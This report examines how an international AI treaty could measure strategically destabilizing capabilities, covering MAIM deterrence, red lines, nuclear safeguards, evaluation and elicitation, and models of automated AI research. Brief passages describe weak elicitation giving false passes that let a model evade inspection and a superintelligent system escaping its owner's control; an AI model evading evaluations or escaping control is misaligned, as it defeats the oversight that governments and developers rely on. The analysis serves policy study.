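# Measuring strategically destabilizing AI capabilities for treaty inspection

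## Why would an AI treaty need to measure what a model can do?

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training. Developers run very large amounts of data through it on specialized chips and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The most advanced models write software, carry out research tasks and find security flaws in computer systems. Researchers in security policy have proposed international agreements under which inspectors would check the largest AI projects, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear plants. Such an agreement has to separate models that anyone may build from models that threaten the balance of power. It could do this with a capability threshold, a stated level of what a model can do at which some duty or restriction begins. A capability threshold that triggers inspection or limits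 under an international agreement is an inspection threshold.

Governments already regard each other's AI with suspicion. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. On the American side, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Chinese systems a serious and growing threat. Neither country can easily tell which of the other's projects deserve the worry. A satellite photograph of a data center will not show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system with military uses.

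### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of how states might respond to this fear is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on all rivals. The three argue that rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter anyone from trying.

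The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers and, at the top, broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, so its leaders have to judge an unfinished project.

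Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat of attack at "destabilizing" AI projects, and they want states to distinguish these from acceptable uses so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. Their main example of a destabilizing project is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. The three critical capabilities listed in an appendix are highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and, again, fully autonomous AI research. Other statements of the idea are less specific. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the accompanying op-ed in TIME, urges the United States to make clear that any rival "destabilizing AI project" will provoke retaliation. A Chinese official could not tell from that sentence which projects it covers.

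Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes that this kind of vagueness can cause in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, which could lead to sabotage and perhaps retaliation. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond. As evidence that chips and buildings can mislead, Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Its release surprised senior officials of two US administrations. Arnold also describes how uncertainty can escalate, since each side has a reason to strike first if it suspects that the other thinks a breakthrough is near.

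### The dispute over red lines

A red line is an act that one state has told another it will not tolerate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that AI development offers one. They point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and that even building a weapon is fairly visible for countries outside the recognized nuclear powers. AI progress comes in small increments, so a state can advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that no single one justifies a response. They ask at what level of development China would be expected to act.

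David Abecassis develops the objection more systematically in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay. It is part of a series by individual staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence. He draws a checklist from the literature on deterrence, and three of its items concern red lines. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. He thinks *Superintelligence Strategy* does badly on these criteria.

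Abecassis argues that when a rival deploys automated researchers, it is about the last point at which anyone could react, and some people think the recursion could run too fast for others to notice and respond. The recursion also has no clear starting point, because the help that models give to human researchers grows smoothly. Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, has other problems. Frontier models improve broadly, so a model built for programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government has to follow all this from a distance.

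He also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when its threat applies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, makes a related point that security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough that rival states can see each other's progress and sabotage it.

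In September 2025, Hendrycks answered the critics with Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation without human help, is a usable red line. A recursion in a rival state would clearly warrant disruption, and most projections give it months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines stated in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Law also constrains people with imprecise words like "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general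 intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is too empty to shape a rival's expectations. They would start with an ambiguous line and sharpen it through continuing talks. If talks fail, the early, milder acts of sabotage would serve as a message.

The reply is a reasonable defense of deterrence, but it is less useful for a treaty. The generals' warning doesn't specify how large an attack is forbidden, but everyone would notice if the power grid went down. With an AI project, it can be unclear whether the forbidden event has happened at all. An inspector has to record whether a particular model falls within the rule, and both governments have to accept the answer. Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this when they say that enforcing finer-grained restrictions requires transparency and verification.

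Mutual understanding is also scarce. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it. Secrecy about criteria makes this worse. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that it is not releasing the framework publicly. Without seeing the framework, officials in Beijing cannot know which limits to stay within.

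Some analysts would rather depend less on such lines. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less need to know exactly when it occurred. But mutual restraint still requires the two sides to agree on what they are refraining from.

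### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear safeguards are an example of a workable answer. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For high enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. Below 20% enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

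Alongside the amount stands a time. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, on the assumption that it has already built the factories and tested the process:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or high enriched uranium, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
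| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

Conversion time determines how quickly inspectors have to notice that material is missing. An older IAEA glossary defines this detection time as the maximum time that may elapse between the diversion of material and its detection. The current edition links it to an "acquisition path", the sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. A state might, for example, divert spent fuel from a declared store, reprocess it in secret at a declared plant, and convert the product to plutonium metal at a hidden site. Each step is a physical process, and engineers can estimate how long it takes. Inspectors have to check material more often the closer it is to the end of the path.

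Even these numbers are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of the material needed for a pure fission weapon. By these estimates, a 20-kiloton weapon requires 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium if the builder has low technical skill and 3 kilograms if the builder is highly skilled. For highly enriched uranium, the figures are 16 and 5 kilograms. Processing losses may explain part of the difference from the agency's figures. Still, the critics and the agency disagree only about how many kilograms of the same materials are needed on the same route to a bomb, and inspectors can work without settling that.

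AI has no agreed equivalent of either number. Nobody has established what test score, or how many copies of a model, would give a state the means to dominate its rivals, because nobody has mapped the steps from one to the other. A detection time is equally hard to set, because estimates of how long recursive self-improvement would take to produce superintelligence range from days to years. Plutonium also stays the same between inspections unless someone processes it, whereas a developer can make an existing model more capable with new software. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank skeptical of arms control, concludes that treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error, since AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear safeguards wholesale, but it does not rule out inspecting for narrower things, and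 proposals differ over what those should be.

### Inputs, activities and capabilities

A limit on inputs restricts what goes into making a model, above all computing power. A treaty might, for instance, cap the number of advanced chips that a state may concentrate in one data center. Abecassis prefers controls on chip factories and large concentrations of computing power because outsiders can monitor them, though he accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would track chips much as states track enriched uranium, but they propose no numerical ceiling on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but DeepSeek showed that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware, which weakens a limit on inputs.

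Other rules would restrict what people and machines do with the hardware. The leading example is a ban on fully autonomous AI research, the process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. The ban would not restrict ordinary uses of AI, but inspectors would need to see what is running on the chips and how much of the work humans still direct.

A capability limit restricts what a finished model can do, however its developers made it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a red line against training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. Remler argues for judging Chinese systems in absolute terms, because one that can conduct an autonomous cyber campaign threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues instead that the danger to security comes from the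 gap between states. Determining that gap would still require measuring the capabilities of both sides.

A treaty that limits inputs or activities still has to measure capabilities. Whoever sets a ceiling on chips must base the number on what they believe models trained beneath it can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the computing requirements of worrying capabilities among its open questions. Inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous research would face a similar problem if they found a laboratory where people sign off on every experiment. They would need to determine whether those people contribute anything or whether the systems could carry on without them.

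### Benchmarks, evaluations and elicitation

An evaluation is any organized attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. For example, experts may question the model for a week, or researchers may compare people working with and without it. A benchmark is more standardized. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can give different models the same test.

The score depends on the testers as well as on the model. Testers who ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software can show it the code and accept its first answer, or they can let it run the program, keep notes, use a security analyst's tools and try several hundred times. The effort, tools and computing power that testers use to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation. Software that surrounds a model and lets it plan, remember and use tools is called scaffolding. Further training after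 the main run, known as post-training, can also add to a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities can grow after its first evaluations, as does Abecassis.

Inspectors can learn more from a high score than from a low one. If a model completes a hard task unaided and had not seen the answer in training, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too early. Stopping too early can produce a false pass, which places a model below a threshold it has crossed. Companies that test their own products can make this error because they are rushed or have a small budget. Under a treaty, a government that wanted to keep a model out of inspection would also gain from weak elicitation, meaning tests that don't bring out the model's full ability.

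## What makes a capability decisive between states?

Before inspectors can test whether a model has crossed a threshold, governments have to agree which abilities the threshold covers. These are usually abilities that could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as a project having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis). Bostrom meant any project that might build superintelligence, whether a company or a government ran it. Between states, an advantage is decisive if rivals cannot undo it. Having better drones, faster growth or a stronger negotiating position is not enough.

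### Mass harm is a different problem

A capability can be extremely dangerous without being decisive. Suppose a model could guide an untrained person through designing and releasing a highly infectious pathogen. The political scientist James Fearon considers this possibility in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. The attack might kill many people, but it would not give the attacker control over anyone. A government that used the same weapon would risk retaliation and would have to protect its own population from the disease. Fearon guesses that the most worrying effects of AGI on national security will come from terrorism and subversion by individuals and small groups.

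The expert-level virology on Hendrycks and colleagues' list may well deserve controls even if it gives neither state dominance, because the United States and China would both lose if terrorists acquired it. Fearon compares this common interest to the one Washington and Moscow found in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A rule against dominance is harder to agree on, because a state would have to give up something it might want. Mateusz also points out that an AI system might be able to destabilize civilization without reliably shifting the geopolitical order in favor of either side.

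### Five tests

Five tests follow from the definition: how large the advantage is, how quickly it arrives, how long it lasts, whether other states can counter it, and whether a state can convert it into power.

Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A superpower that already produced a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its production to match everyone else combined, though producing more than its opponent did not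 win the United States the war in Vietnam.

The speed of a capability gain matters because rivals can respond to it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity. They could also see where the leader was heading and intervene before it got there.

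Whether a capability is decisive also depends on how long the lead lasts. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found historical examples in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length is harmless if the leader cannot use it in time, but it could be decisive if progress accelerates, because a project that starts slightly behind may be far behind by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to secure a permanent one, so the lead has to last only until the leader can shut out its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop all other AI programs, by threat or by military action.

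Convertibility is how easily a state can put knowledge into practice. Fearon gives the example of an AI system that produces brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Someone still has to build the factories, and then a military has to make thousands of decisions before it can fight with the drones.

### Nuclear retaliation as a counter

The remaining test, whether rivals have a counter, is the hardest to pass. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, and therefore on its economy. A nuclear state can lose on the battlefield and still destroy the winner's cities, so even enormous economic growth driven by AI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another.

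Fearon argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The target could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because a desperate adversary could smuggle bombs in. Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which he plainly regards as far-fetched.

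An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point acknowledges that advanced AI might detect submarines by their wakes or by tiny temperature disturbances in the sea, which would undermine the survival of nuclear forces. AI might also produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. But it would help states hide their forces too, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate submarines. The essay expects this old contest to become faster, with decisive leads that may be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

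Fearon's argument is convincing about the conquest of a nuclear power whose forces are well prepared, but it doesn't cover every form of decisive advantage. He accepts that early users of AI might seize marginal territory, and that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military communications could greatly help conventional operations, at least in the short run. The countermeasures he describes also take time to build, and a rival might not have that time if the leap were fast enough.

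### The submarine example

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, approach the problem through interviews with senior national security figures. They describe three pathways by which AI could change relations between states:

- **Deterrence and the projection of force.** The main uncertainty is whether AI will greatly accelerate militarily important science.
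- **Resources for national power.** A state with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity might make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, or it might have spent its money badly.
- **Understanding the competitive environment.** AI might work out secrets from public information, or rediscover a classified algorithm without any spying.

Their main example, which belongs to the first pathway, is submarine detection. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. Engineers already use AI to separate the magnetic trace of a hull from background noise. Others use it to search for superconductors that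 work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough in that search.

The table applies the five tests to this case and to the pathogen.

| Test | Model that helps terrorists design a pathogen | AI-driven submarine detection |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Potentially enormous harm | Very large, if it exposes every submarine |
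| Speed | Possibly fast | Fast compared with the decades a submarine serves |
| Duration | Short, if the knowledge spreads | Unclear; rivals may develop the same sensors or better hiding |
| Absence of a counter | Fails against states, which can retaliate | Doubtful; decoys, mobile launchers and bombers remain |
| Convertibility | Fails; killing people does not bring control over a state | Doubtful; needs sensors across the oceans and weapons ready to strike |

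The pathogen clearly would not give a state dominance. It is doubtful that submarine detection would, and the answer depends more on sensors, missiles and the rival's response than on anything a tester could observe in a model. An inspector might find that a model is excellent at physics, but a military analyst would have to judge whether that threatens anyone's submarines.

Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality, and how long computing power takes to become available after a government decides to mobilize it. These state-level measurements would give some information about convertibility, which a test of a single model leaves out.

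### When would a lagging state attack?

The danger of a lead also depends on how abruptly it grows. Pruet and colleagues imagine a state that is permanently behind its rival in AI and can either attack the rival's AI program or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging state loses by attacking and does not suffer unacceptably by waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to attack. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, between these cases. They also mention that the effects of planning further ahead than an opponent can might arrive in jumps.

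A simple illustration, with invented numbers, makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's lead becomes decisive, *L* the loss to the lagging state if it does, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation. The lagging state attacks if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

With *L* = 100 and *C* = 20, the state attacks once *p* exceeds 0.2 if an attack always works, or 0.4 if it works only half the time. Under gradual progress, *p* may stay below the threshold for years while the state keeps checking, but abrupt progress might push *p* past it between one intelligence report and the next.

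Now suppose the state's analysts are unsure about *p*. They think the rival is equally likely to be far from a breakthrough (*p* = 0.05) or close to one (*p* = 0.45). The average is 0.25, so waiting has an expected loss of 25. Attacking has a loss of 20, so the state attacks. There is a 50% chance that *p* is actually 0.05, in which case the state should have waited.

With a reliable inspection, the lagging state would wait in the harmless case, with an expected loss of 5, and attack in the dangerous case, with an expected loss of 20. Its average expected loss would fall by 7.5, from 20 to 12.5, and the leading state would be attacked half as often. But if the inspectors gave a false pass in the dangerous case, the lagging state would wait, with an expected loss of 45.

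Uncertainty can also lead a state to do too little. If the analysts gave the dangerous case one chance in four, the average would be 0.15 and the state would wait in both cases. Pruet and colleagues raise a similar concern, writing that inaction in the face of great uncertainty may have created a period of "false stability". A nervous leader who acted on the worst plausible estimate would still attack.

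The *p* in this calculation is what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could motivate an attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise treat the expectation of an overwhelming, lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk when it drives an all-out race. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence is resilient therefore calms a crisis only if the leaders involved accept it.

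States may have little evidence of whether a rival has built superintelligence. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, sees the long period of ambiguity as the main danger and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, responds that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. An inspection system would be one way to provide the transparency Kreps wants without speeding up the race.

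### Does power come from invention or adoption?

All of this assumes that a lead in building AI could become a lead in power, which many people doubt. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that cannot do so to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes invention (developing methods), innovation (turning them into products) and diffusion (the products' spread through society). A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Diffusion requires people to adopt the editor and change how they work. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products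 built on it are useful. According to the project's newsletter of the same name, a technology's social effects come from its interaction with people and are hard to predict from the technology alone.

Jeffrey Ding, a scholar cited in the Modern War Institute essay, finds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. He argues that a state's ability to absorb such technologies at scale often matters more than its ability to invent them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* concludes that the United States should prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. If this is right, inspections limited to the most advanced models could miss a country that makes far better use of slightly older ones.

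The best reply is that some uses need very little adoption. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once a group automates AI research. The group could then interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The first step takes place inside an AI laboratory, so it doesn't depend on an army or a national economy adopting AI. The later steps require factories and soldiers, so Fearon's and Danzig's objections apply to them. How much slow adoption protects a rival therefore depends on the capability and on whether the leader can block the rival's progress before turning its own lead into weapons.

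Researchers also disagree about what a possible lead would justify. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage superintelligence is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Their reply depends on the premise that a lead in superintelligence could bring dominance. If nuclear deterrence and slow adoption would keep the lead from becoming decisive, it is much harder to call the sabotage self-defense.

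### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and try to show that this premise defeats the case for racing to build it. The case for racing also assumes that states know about this advantage and act rationally to survive. A rival would then have strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival can steal the research and keep up if the project is open to espionage, but is more likely to use force if the project is too secure for that.

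Winning a decisive lead brings two further dangers. First, a system able to overwhelm the world's militaries would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to gain such a lead would leave little time to develop safeguards. Second, the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

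Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, so with these payoffs even quite poor verification can be enough.

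The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of a race who expect to keep control of the system and use it well would choose a high value. Katzke and Futerman also describe how fear alone can produce a race. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, might rationally go ahead.

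If superintelligence turns out not to be decisive, a race to build it offers less to win but could still do harm. Mateusz suggests that both sides might end up worse off, in a standoff like the nuclear one, with more destructive forces and no way to prevail. Katzke and Futerman's solution is an agreement limited to superintelligence projects. They expect these projects to be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI work because they need the largest data centers. They concede that the distinction would become harder to make if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required.

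## Why is automated AI research the leading candidate?

Better AI research could produce models that are stronger at physics, cyberattack and military planning all at once, whereas better submarine detection would help a state mainly at sea. Automated AI research could also lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop that Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that in 2024 international scientists suggested a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

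The argument that such a loop would upset the balance of power has five steps:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. A developer can run a great many copies of them at once.
3. Better systems do better research, so progress speeds up.
4. A small lead therefore grows into a large one.
5. The leader can turn its advantage in AI into every other capability, including military ones.

### How large could an automated workforce be?

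Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case in detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The authors include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. One automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

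The number of copies is easier to estimate. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands employed by today's leading companies.

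The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than current models do. A company that used all of these chips for research would have none left to serve its customers. And a million copies of one model may be worth much less than a million people. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the copies all have the same training, and argues that a self-improvement loop without diverse input will converge on the same few ideas.

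### A simple model of the loop

Whether progress speeds up depends on a race between two effects. Better software provides more automated researchers, but the remaining discoveries get harder to find. A small model shows which effect wins. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *K* be cumulative research effort, the total of all research done so far. Suppose that

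*A* = *K*^*r*.

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies software quality by 2^*r*. Once AI does all the research, the research effort added each month, d*K*/d*t*, is proportional to the number of automated researchers, *A*.

To double *A*, researchers have to raise *K* by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large. Each doubling thus takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the last.

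With *r* = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes about 0.71 times as long and progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long and progress slows down. At *r* = 1, the research needed and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes the same time. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 1. AI still improves when *r* is below 1, but more and more slowly.

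The table applies the same model to two projects with equal computing power on the same path, one of them three months ahead. It shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace of improvement in training software.

| Return to research | 3 months after the leader starts | After 12 months | After 14 months |
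|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| *r* = 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 10 |

With *r* = 2, a modest advantage becomes a tenfold one in little more than a year. But the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader does, so the leader benefits from the wider gap only if it can use it within those three months.

The model also implies, absurdly, that with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software quality becomes infinite after about 15 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that improvements feed back instantly. Each cycle of the feedback loop actually takes time, and he proves that growth can become infinite by some date only if that time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation took three months, growth could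 be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. Ord still expects such a loop to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### How large is *r*?

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI. The paper uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compares it with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the dividing line. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include the line.

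Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how fast a fully automated loop would accelerate if nothing else held it back. They find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Their version of the model defines *r* as the ratio of λ, which measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time, to β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an *r* of about 1.39. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, which would give rivals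 another half a year to notice.

The data are also weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models adopted from computer vision. If the other fields grew more slowly, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. The rapid growth in computing power over the same years creates a bias in the other direction. Some software improvements only help in very large training runs, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill add that economists built the model for economies growing by a few percent a year, and that nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

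A direct estimate of research effort at OpenAI, based on growth in its staff and computing power, is less favorable to an explosion, with an *r* of about 0.96. If the number of automated researchers grows while computing power for experiments does not, *r* falls to a third of its value, under a standard assumption about how the two combine. The highest central estimate would then fall from 1.9 to 0.63, and each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last.

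*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more productive AI research has to become, for each point that models gain on a capability index, before progress accelerates without extra people or chips. The index combines many benchmark scores on a common scale, and the estimated threshold is roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026. If research became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's engineers reported, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so AI research had probably not passed the threshold. They also think the productivity gain per point is rising. In a 2026 note for the evaluation nonprofit METR, two of them write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid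 acceleration.

### Bottlenecks

Engineers have long known that speeding up part of a process may do little for the whole. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the formula. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose AI works ten times faster than people. If it takes over 80% of the work, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster, and if it takes over 50%, only 1.8 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise these figures only to 5 and 2, because people would still need the same time for their share.

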